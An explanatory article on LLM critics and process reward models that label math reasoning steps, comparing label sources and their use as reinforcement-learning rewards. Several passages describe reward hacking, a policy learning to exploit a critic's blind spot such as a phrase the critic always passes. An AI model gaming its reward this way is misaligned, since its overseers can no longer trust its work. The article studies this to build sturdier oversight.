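# LLM critics that label reasoning steps, and whether their labels can train a policy by reinforcement learning

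## What are step labels and critics, and why train on them?

A language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematics problem. A critic is a language model that judges this working. Many critics mark each step as correct or incorrect, or give it a score between 0 and 1. These marks are called step labels. Early work used them mainly to pick the best of several finished solutions. Researchers have since tried them as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

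*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers refine frontier models after their initial training, and its examples include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. In mathematics, the score used in this training usually comes from a program that checks the final answer. Step labels could replace or supplement that check, which doesn't assess the reasoning steps that led to the answer.

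### A small example

A customer buys four pens at $3 each and pays with $20. How much change is due? Suppose a model writes this solution:

1. The pens cost 12.
2. The change is 20 minus 12.
3. That is 7.
4. The answer is $7.

The correct answer is $8. An answer checker is a rule or program that compares a solution's final answer with a known correct one. Here it checks only line 4 and returns 0 because the answer there is 7. It would return 1 for any solution ending in 8, whatever the earlier lines contained.

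A good critic reads all four lines and labels steps 1 and 2 "correct" and step 3 "incorrect". Conventions differ on how to label step 4, which accurately copies a wrong number. Some critics output numbers instead, such as 0.98, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.10. A critic trained to output a score after each step is called a process reward model, or PRM. A generative critic writes out its reasoning about the solution before giving its verdicts.

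The checker needs the correct answer, 8, in advance, but then it rarely misjudges the final answer. The critic needs no answer key and gives more detail, but it can make mistakes, such as marking step 3 as correct or step 2 as wrong. How often it does so depends partly on who or what labeled its training data.

### From a reward to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a problem, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling from these probabilities repeatedly produces a solution. The solution is scored with a number called the reward. The policy update then slightly changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward solutions more probable and those of low-reward solutions less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes the training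 of reasoning models as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, moving the model towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions.

If the policy always solves a problem, a reward of 1 for solving it again gives no reason to change the policy. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the difference, suitably scaled, is called the advantage. A positive advantage raises a solution's probability and a negative one lowers it, with larger advantages in either direction causing larger changes.

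The algorithm that most of the work on step labels builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses the group's average reward:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

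If the policy samples four solutions to the pen problem, and one ends in 8 and the other three in 7, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Two further terms in the objective stabilise training. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model.

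Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. With two correct answers out of four, the advantages are only +1 and −1, while a single correct answer out of sixteen has an advantage of about 3.87. Some researchers leave out the division for this reason. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does so because the advantage of a rare correct answer grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero. But Lambert points out that without the division, hard problems with one lucky success, which may be the most instructive, carry less weight.

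Now suppose that all four solutions end in 7. Every reward is 0, which equals the mean, so all four advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the policy. The same happens when all four solutions are right.

The reward in these examples is an outcome reward, which is one number for the whole solution. A process reward scores individual steps, so steps 1 and 3 of the pen solution can receive different numbers. *DeepSeekMath* described GRPO with both kinds of reward. The similar terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision" have a different meaning in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that much of this literature starts from. There they refer to two ways of training the critic, and the paper did not use either to train a policy.

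### What a check of the final answer leaves out

Advocates of step labels make two complaints about outcome rewards, both stated in *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026). The first is that the policy learns nothing from these rewards on problems it never solves. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the group has G answers, the chance that all the rewards agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, under 1% of groups of eight are unanimous. At a success rate of 5%, about two thirds are unanimous, nearly always because every answer is wrong. Larger groups help, but slowly. Even with the 64 answers per question that *DeepSeekMath* sampled, just over half of the groups would contain no correct answer to a problem with a 1% success rate.

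This is common in practice. Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of problems on which a policy earned no reward, before and after one pass of GRPO training through the data. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 78.2% on the harder DAPO-MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model did barely better, ending at 39.3% and 77.5%. Both are small, older models, and today's strongest would leave far fewer MATH problems unsolved. But the share depends on how well the problems match the model, so it is a poor measure of any fixed level of difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how prompts drift towards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and how the range of prompts the model can still learn from shrinks as it improves.

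How much this lost signal hurts training is harder to determine. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. Some of that correlation is nearly automatic, since a weaker checkpoint fails more problems. The result is consistent with lost signal holding weaker checkpoints back, but doesn't show that it does.

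Some remedies don't involve a critic. According to Lambert, many teams filter their data beforehand and keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, which saves computing but discards the hardest problems. Phan and colleagues instead reveal part of a reference solution as a hint when every attempt fails, then train the policy to reproduce its improved solution without the hint. This works only if someone has already written a reference solution. A critic can help by giving wrong solutions different scores. Among four wrong solutions to the pen problem, one may make a mistake only in the final subtraction while another adds 4 and 3 instead of multiplying them. The answer checker gives both 0, but a critic can score the first above the second, so the advantages are no longer all zero.

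The other complaint concerns credit assignment, which means working out which steps made a solution succeed or fail. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a solution the same advantage. In the wrong pen solution, "the pens cost 12" is penalized as much as "that is 7", although only the second is a mistake. Mistakes can also be rewarded. A solution that puts the cost at 13 and then computes 20 minus 13 as 8 ends on the right number, so both of its mistakes get an advantage of 1.73. Lightman and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that models trained on outcomes regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, though they think MATH arguably exaggerates the problem.

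This complaint is weaker than it first looks, because an outcome reward can locate a faulty step by comparing samples, with no step labels. Suppose that all four sampled solutions, one right and three wrong, are equally long and open with the identical line "the pens cost 12". That line gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which cancel. The net effect falls on the lines where the solutions differ, which is where the mistake is. The comparison should get noisier as solutions grow longer and share less wording, and Agrawal and colleagues accordingly see the greatest difficulty in long solutions where a few steps decide the result. Step labels might locate the mistake with fewer samples, but only experiments can show whether they do.

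A third motive is that some tasks have no answer to check. If the pen question instead asked for a demonstration that the customer can buy two more pens with the change, every solution would end with the same sentence, which the question supplied. A solution that wrongly calculated the change as $7 would still reach the true conclusion that the customer can afford another $6. Only reading the steps can separate a sound argument from a faulty one. The same is true of mathematical proofs and much scientific and legal argument. Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to become scarcer in more complex domains, and observed that without such an answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. A critic's errors are also hardest to notice in these tasks, because there is no reliable checker to compare its labels against.

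### Ranking, reviewing and rewarding

Critics have three uses, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The best-known results concern ranking. A fixed model writes many solutions to a problem, the critic scores them all, and the top-scoring one becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues tested this with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. They multiplied the step scores to get a score for each solution, so the pen solution, with step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.10, would get about 0.004 and rank near the bottom. Their critic, trained on human step labels, picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the test problems. It beat both a critic trained on final answers and a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The study deliberately excluded reinforcement learning of the model that wrote the solutions. Zheng,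 Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, also treat using critics to help a model answer and using them for reinforcement learning as separate uses.

A critic can also help a human reviewer. If it flags step 3, the reviewer redoes the subtraction to see whether the step is wrong. A false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss. A missed error is worse, particularly if the reviewer has come to rely on the flags, but the reviewer can still reject a flag or mark an error the critic missed.

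In both of these uses, the critic's verdicts do not change the model that writes the solutions, but they do when the critic supplies the reward. Suppose a critic passes any step that contains the phrase "as is easily checked", and the policy writes this phrase in one solution out of a thousand. A test of the critic on the policy's solutions would barely reveal the flaw, because it can affect at most 0.1% of them. If the critic ranked ten candidate solutions, the phrase would appear in at least one of them about 1% of the time. During training, however, each wrong solution that passes because of the phrase earns a higher reward than it should, and the next update makes the phrase a little more likely. After enough updates, the flaw may affect most solutions. Repeated selection can cause this even if the policy has no notion of the critic.

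Ranking creates some of the same pressure, since the top scorer among 1,860 candidates may rank first because the critic overrates it. The growing lead that Lightman and colleagues saw is decent evidence that their critic withstood this pressure. But ranking can only choose from what the original model already writes. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning shifts a model's output probabilities much further from their starting point than choosing the best of several samples does, and treats some exploitation of a learned reward as unavoidable.

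Agrawal and colleagues used a PRM whose scores tracked correctness reasonably well on MATH problems, yet a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on those scores alone ended up far less accurate than one trained on the answer check. At 7 billion parameters, the two policies were nearly equally accurate. Zheng and colleagues rate PRMs as easier to exploit than rewards tied to the final answer, but their evidence is an indirect measurement showing that token length varies more across steps than across whole solutions.

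*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, describes a related problem in which an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy as training proceeds. It therefore keeps training the reward model on the policy's newest solutions, with 10% of older data mixed in. If so, a critic's measured accuracy applies to the policy that wrote the test solutions, and may not hold for that policy after a few thousand more updates.

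## What does a label on a step mean, and who supplies it?

To measure a critic's accuracy, researchers must decide what the right label is, and they have defined it differently. A label can mean that the step is correct, that the solution can still succeed from there, or that the step raised the chance of success. These are usually called correctness, value and progress.

Correctness depends only on the step, the problem and the lines before it. Value is the probability that some model, continuing from the end of the step, reaches the right final answer. Progress is the difference that the step makes to this probability. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define it as

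progress of a step = value after the step − value before it

which makes it a kind of advantage, with the value before the step as the baseline.

Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of solving the pen problem when it starts, and writes a solution in which it repairs its own slip. With invented values, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 12. | yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
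| 2. The change is 20 minus 12. | yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3. That is 7. | no | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4. But 12 plus 7 is only 19, so the change is 8. | yes | 1.00 | +0.60 |

Step 3 is false, but its value is well above zero because this policy often catches such mistakes. For a policy that never rechecks its work, the value would be close to zero. Step 2 is correct but makes no progress. Step 4 makes the most progress, but only because there was a mistake to fix. The progress column adds up to 0.20, the rise in value from 0.80 to 1.00. Any route to the right answer would have the same total, so making a mistake and then fixing it adds nothing to the total.

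Value and progress also depend on which model continues the solution after a step. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. A very strong prover reaches the right answer after almost any step and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so in both cases progress stays near zero and doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. They recommend a prover that differs from the policy, and can be weaker than it, but succeeds after some of the policy's steps and not others.

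Researchers disagree about what a step reward should measure. Setlur and colleagues, who report sizeable gains from training on progress, argue that when the goal is a correct final answer, step rewards should serve that goal, and that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue instead that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a separate value model should predict future success. By contrast, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a PRM's score as the probability of eventual success. The choice matters most where there is no final answer to check, as with a proof, because nobody can then estimate value or progress by counting correct answers.

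Many labels blend these meanings. Lightman and colleagues told their human labellers to mark a correct step positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it didn't. The judge prompt in *PRISM* (2026) similarly gives 0 to a correct but trivial step. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) has GPT-5.6 grade a step's validity and its "local progress" on separate scales. That kind of progress is judged by reading the step, not by measuring a change in the success rate.

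### Steps after the first error

In the original pen solution, step 3 gives 7 instead of 8, and step 4 copies the 7 into the answer. The right label for step 4 depends on the convention. Lightman and colleagues mostly stopped labelling at the first wrong step, which kept the cost down, so step 4 would have no label. Zhang and colleagues delete everything after the first step labelled incorrect, because they say validity no longer matters by then. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks all the later steps incorrect. *PRISM* marks only the later steps that depend on the mistake, including step 4. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, so step 4 would presumably be correct.

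Labelling steps only up to the first error made sense when models rarely recovered from one, but newer reasoning models often do. For these models, *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts afresh with a sound approach.

Yang and colleagues tested how well existing critics handle repairs, using two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had mistakes that the model later fixed. The best of three critics accepted 98% of the flawless solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. A critic trained on automatic labels from 2023 accepted 79% and 27%. Part of this drop comes from a difference in convention, since a critic trained to treat one wrong step as fatal should reject the repaired solutions. In reinforcement learning, though, such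 a critic would penalise a policy for noticing and fixing its own mistakes.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repair into the critic. For each step it predicts a "break" probability, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a "repair" probability, that the step rescues an invalid one. The score then follows from the previous score:

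P(valid now) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair

If the pen solution has a 0.95 chance of being valid after step 2, and step 3 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0, the score falls to 0.095. A correction with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0 then raises it to about 0.91. Gan and colleagues trained the critic on human step labels and on solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. Because the human labels stop at the first error, they contain no repairs, and the critic must learn about repair almost entirely from the overall labels.

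Papers also differ on what counts as one step. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, and Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. Yang and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines cut long reasoning into too many pieces, some of which made little sense alone. They instead had a language model divide the text into self-contained units, and trained a generator on about 2,000 solutions divided this way.

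These choices affect the scores. If the first three steps in the pen example were written on one line, the correct multiplication would share a negative label with the faulty subtraction. If a critic gives every correct step 0.98 and multiplies the step scores, a flawless solution scores 0.92 when split into four steps and 0.67 when split into twenty. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind against solutions with more steps.

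### Labels from people

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. The researchers kept testing labellers with hidden questions throughout and removed those whose performance fell too far. A pass mark of 75% suggests that even careful people disagree on a fair number of steps.

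Labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. The answer helped them catch their own misunderstandings, so the labels relied partly on an answer key, which labellers of proofs or legal arguments wouldn't have.

In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, Lightman and colleagues picked solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current critic rated highly, since the critic had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the critic between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase end in the right answer, although 74% of the individual steps are correct. From a smaller experiment in which their large critic replaced the human labellers, they estimate that this kind of selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions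 at random.

The study tested the resulting critic only on choosing among finished solutions, and the labels did not transfer perfectly to other models' work. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a critic trained on their automatic labels ranked solutions to MATH problems better than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to differences between PRM800K's solutions and the open-model solutions being ranked.

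### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd replaces the human labeller with sampling. It cuts a solution off after the step being labelled and has a language model, the "completer", write several continuations. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. The method checks only these final answers, although the survey by Zheng and colleagues describes it as checking steps with symbolic tools. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does.

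If the pen solution is cut after "that is 7" and continued eight times, five continuations keep the error and answer 7, while three correct it and answer 8. The soft label is 3/8. The hard label is 1, so the false step is marked as correct in the training data.

This is a false positive, and it becomes more likely as completers get better at correcting themselves. A false negative happens when the step is correct but the completer can't finish the problem. If all eight continuations of a correct step go wrong, its hard label is 0. A soft label has the same weakness, because three successes out of eight could come from a correct step in a hard problem as easily as from an incorrect step. Soft labels are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.17 for eight samples when the true success rate is 0.375.

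Sampling more continuations makes soft labels more precise but hard labels more lenient. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

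That 86% comes from a small sample of grade-school problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human ones on the harder problems of PRM800K and found only 61–67% agreement across seven completers. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct, so on data with that mix, calling every step correct would agree with the human labels more often. Larger completers didn't help. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with mathematical training reached 66%.

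The labels also vary with the completer. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions twice, using two completers of similar size, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in long solutions. The method also takes a lot of compute. Labelling about a million steps with eight continuations each took them roughly 23,000 A100 GPU-hours, or 83 seconds per step on one GPU.

### Labels from a judge, and how the sources compare

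The third common source is a language model judge, which reads the solution and labels each step right or wrong. This method assesses correctness directly and needs no continuations. The judge can work without an answer key, but the labels are then only as good as its understanding of the problem. Checks against human labels are often small. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which is about answering questions using search, the research team labelled 50 attempts by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. Other sources are less common. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from a formal proof checker, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains critics without human step labels or known answers.

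Zhang and colleagues compared the three main sources of labels by training critics on each and testing them in two ways. In first-error identification, a critic must find the earliest wrong step in a solution or label the solution error-free. The score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. In the other test, the critic picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

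| Source of labels | Training samples | First-error identification (balanced F1) | Best of eight (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The Monte Carlo and judge labels are on the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. The human row is harder to interpret because PRM800K has different solutions, chosen to fool a critic, which may explain some of the human row's lead.

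The ranking behind the averages changes with difficulty. On grade-school problems, the critic trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9 for the critic trained on the judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, its F1 was 19.8 against 36.1. There it accepted only 54% of flawless solutions, while the critic trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. One would expect this if the completer often failed to finish hard problems and so gave correct steps negative labels.

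The order reverses in the best-of-eight column, but this means little by itself, because the three critics' scores span only one percentage point and a simple majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. Still, the labels' different meanings could explain a reversal. Picking the solution with the right answer requires predicting success, which Monte Carlo labels measure, and a flawed solution with a right answer counts as a good pick. When Zhang and colleagues looked at such solutions separately, a critic trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K.

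To fix this, they kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A critic trained on this data found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels.

The filter works because the two sources tend to make mistakes for different reasons. If Monte Carlo labels are right 70% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62% of steps (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and 90% of those shared labels are right. The gain is smaller if both tend to be wrong on the same steps. The filter also discards the steps on which they disagree, which are probably the hard ones. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applied a similar filter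 to programming, requiring agreement on every step, and kept 69,400 of 165,700 labels, very close to the share kept in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on a larger filtered dataset of 1.5 million samples, and it scored 73.5 on first-error identification. The judge that helped label its data, a model ten times as large, scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. So a critic can outperform its labeller if the filter removes enough of the labeller's mistakes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 87.9 on the same test with no special training as a critic. Labels from current judges should therefore be much better than those in the table, and the case for Monte Carlo labels should be weaker.

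### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

It is unclear how to label a step from which only one or two continuations succeed. When Zhang and colleagues required more successes before calling a step correct, their critics got worse with each increase. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels based on very few successes behave like wrong labels and harm training, often because the continuation succeeded by correcting the step. Both findings could hold if these steps include many sound ones from hard problems as well as many mistakes that were later corrected. In that case, no single threshold would separate the two.

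Xie and colleagues try to separate them by having a small language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. A continuation that did so counts as a failure for that step. In the pen example, all three successes came from fixing the 7, so the count drops from three out of eight to zero and the hard label changes from 1 to 0. Agreement with the human labels rose from 61–67% to 67–71%, depending on the completer and the model checking the continuations.

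This leaves the false negatives, because a failed continuation isn't enough to tell whether the step was at fault. For these, Xie and colleagues train a critic on the corrected labels, then replace a label with the critic's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. They then train again, and repeat this three times with a smaller permitted difference each time. The method assumes that when the two differ widely, the label is wrong more often than the critic. It can't remove a mistake that the critic shares with its labels.

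The critic's average F1 for first-error identification rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the correction for repaired mistakes, and to 57.4 after the repeated training. Reaching that score took 128,000 solutions, less than a tenth of the data used to train Zhang and colleagues' critic, which scores 73.5.

Most of the improvement was on flawed solutions. On Olympiad problems, the critic's accuracy at locating the first error rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, but the share of flawless solutions it accepted rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. On Omni-MATH, that share rose from 54.6% to 61.9%. After the correction, the critic still rejected roughly four in ten flawless solutions to the hardest problems. If its labels were used as a reward, they would often penalise a policy for correct work on the problems that it most needs to improve on, though Xie and colleagues tested the critic only on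 finding errors and ranking solutions.

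## How does a critic judge a step?

The two main designs, scoring PRMs and generative critics, both start from an ordinary language model and can learn from the same labels. They differ mainly in how much reasoning the model does between reading a step and judging it.

### Scoring a step directly

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, its internal state. Its last layer normally converts that state into probabilities for the next token. A scoring PRM replaces this layer with a much smaller one, which computes a score at a marker after each step:

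p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state at the marker, w and b are learned weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training pushes the scores towards the labels. For a step with label y, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, give the usual loss, called cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

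Suppose a critic scores the first three steps of the wrong pen solution 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04. The labels are 1, 1 and 0, so the losses are about 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If the critic had scored the faulty third step 0.90, its loss would be 2.30, so confident mistakes affect training the most. With a soft label such as 3/8, the loss is lowest when the score equals the label. The labels therefore determine whether the same network learns to predict correctness or future success.

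Some critics keep the original last layer and answer with a single token. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained scoring critics of this kind for comparison. They receive one step at a time and reply "+" or "−", and the probability of "+" can serve as the score. Such a critic technically generates text, but it does no more reasoning than one with a scoring layer.

Most language models process text from left to right, so the state at a marker depends only on the problem and the text before it. One pass over a finished solution gives all the scores, and step 3 gets the same score whether or not step 4 exists. The drawback is that the critic has to judge each step without writing out any working, even when the step skips five lines of algebra.

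### Writing an analysis first

A generative critic might write this about the third step of the pen solution:

> The step subtracts 12 from 20 and gets 7. But 12 plus 7 is 19, and the customer paid 20, so this step is incorrect.

GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues' critic, also writes a short Python script for each step. In this example, the script could be a single line that prints 20 − 12. A computer runs the script, and the critic reads the output, 8, before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". Because the critic samples its analysis, a second attempt may catch an error that the first missed, so Zhao and colleagues also average the score over several attempts.

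To measure what each part of the analysis contributes, 7-billion-parameter critics were trained with different parts left in. The scores are balanced F1 for identifying the first error on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematics solutions in which people have marked that error.

| What the critic writes before its verdict | Attempts per step | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 60.0 |
| A script that nobody runs | 8 | 64.2 |
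| A script, with its output | 8 | 69.6 |
| An analysis in words | 8 | 78.8 |
| An analysis and a script, with its output | 8 | 80.5 |

The full version scores 75.2 with one attempt, so writing accounts for about 15 points of the gain over the silent critic, and repeated attempts add another 5. Most of the benefit of writing comes from the analysis in words, which makes sense because a script can confirm that 20 − 12 is 8 but can't easily tell whether subtraction was the right operation.

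### What the critic reads, and what it costs

Generative critics also differ in how much of the solution they read. StepWiser receives the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, and judges only the new one. GenPRM does the same but also rereads its own analyses of the earlier steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a critic that reads the whole solution and labels all the steps in one response.

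Later steps can reveal an earlier mistake. If a solution contains "that is 7" followed by "but 12 plus 7 is only 19", a critic that stops at the first line must find the error without the help of the second. But a critic that needs only the steps so far can work while the policy is still writing, for example by having it rewrite a rejected step. A critic that needs the whole solution has to wait until the end, though that is not a problem in reinforcement learning that updates the policy only after it has finished its solutions.

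The computation a critic needs depends on its size and the number of tokens it reads and writes. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) estimates it as two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Writing a solution of about 6,000 tokens takes a 1.5-billion-parameter policy about 18 trillion operations, and reading it takes a 7-billion-parameter scoring PRM about 84 trillion. But a model can read many tokens in parallel and must write them one at a time, so the scoring PRM may finish sooner despite doing more arithmetic.

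Generative critics use many tokens because they write about the solution as well as read it. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, critics that wrote an analysis produced about 1,830 tokens per solution, against 48 for critics that gave only the labels. At 1,830 tokens each, critiques of eight solutions to each of 1,000 problems take nearly 15 million tokens. GenPRM multiplies its token use further when it makes eight attempts at judging every step. Zhao and colleagues found that when few tokens were available, it was better to generate more solutions and take a majority vote, and that using the critic was better only when more tokens were available.

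### Critiques for human reviewers

Written critiques started as an aid to people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked reviewers to find flaws in new summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model, and reviewers with the critiques found about 50% more. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted to mislead, which reviewers found 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

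The extra critiques could have been model mistakes that the reviewers accepted. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the critiques. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers worked with help and 73% when reviewers worked without it, so the help raised the number of critiques without noticeably lowering their quality.

The same models were also trained to judge whether a summary had any flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared these yes-or-no judgements with the written critiques and concluded that even their large models probably detected flaws that they didn't describe. On this account, a written critique reports flaws the model has already detected. In GenPRM, writing also improves the verdict, because the critic works through the step before judging it.

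OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

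Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to rank. A contractor who knows what is wrong can see at once whether a critique mentions it, but may struggle to judge an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the rankings were less consistent. The method's weakness is that the planted bugs were more severe on average than a model's own, and harder for people to spot.

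Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, the paper and OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), disagree about the comparison. The paper reports that contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, while the announcement gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

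CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a rating that low to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

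Its main failure was inventing bugs. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT but far more often than people did, and critics that found more real bugs also tended to invent more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The best balance for training a policy was not determined, because that would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting.

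People working with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness against invented problems better than the critic alone could at any setting. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own. Reviewers often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones. In OpenAI's tests, a second reviewer preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

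CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted passages of code. It did not label every step or supply step rewards to a policy. It would have influenced a policy indirectly, by helping people give better ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better ratings would produce a better policy but didn't test this, and they warned that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own.

Later critics give each step a verdict that a program can read, so their output can be used directly in training. CriticGPT was itself trained on contractors' judgments of the text of its critiques, including whether they contained made-up claims. Most later methods train the critic by checking only whether its verdict matches a label, which is much cheaper but leaves the explanation unchecked.

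### Learning from labelled steps

The simplest way to train a generative critic is to have it imitate analyses by a stronger model. For GenPRM, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an analysis and a script for each step of solutions to problems from MATH. Zhao and colleagues then applied a filter similar to that of Zhang and colleagues. They kept a solution only if a judge's label for every step matched the label from sampled continuations. This left 23,000 examples, about half of the data.

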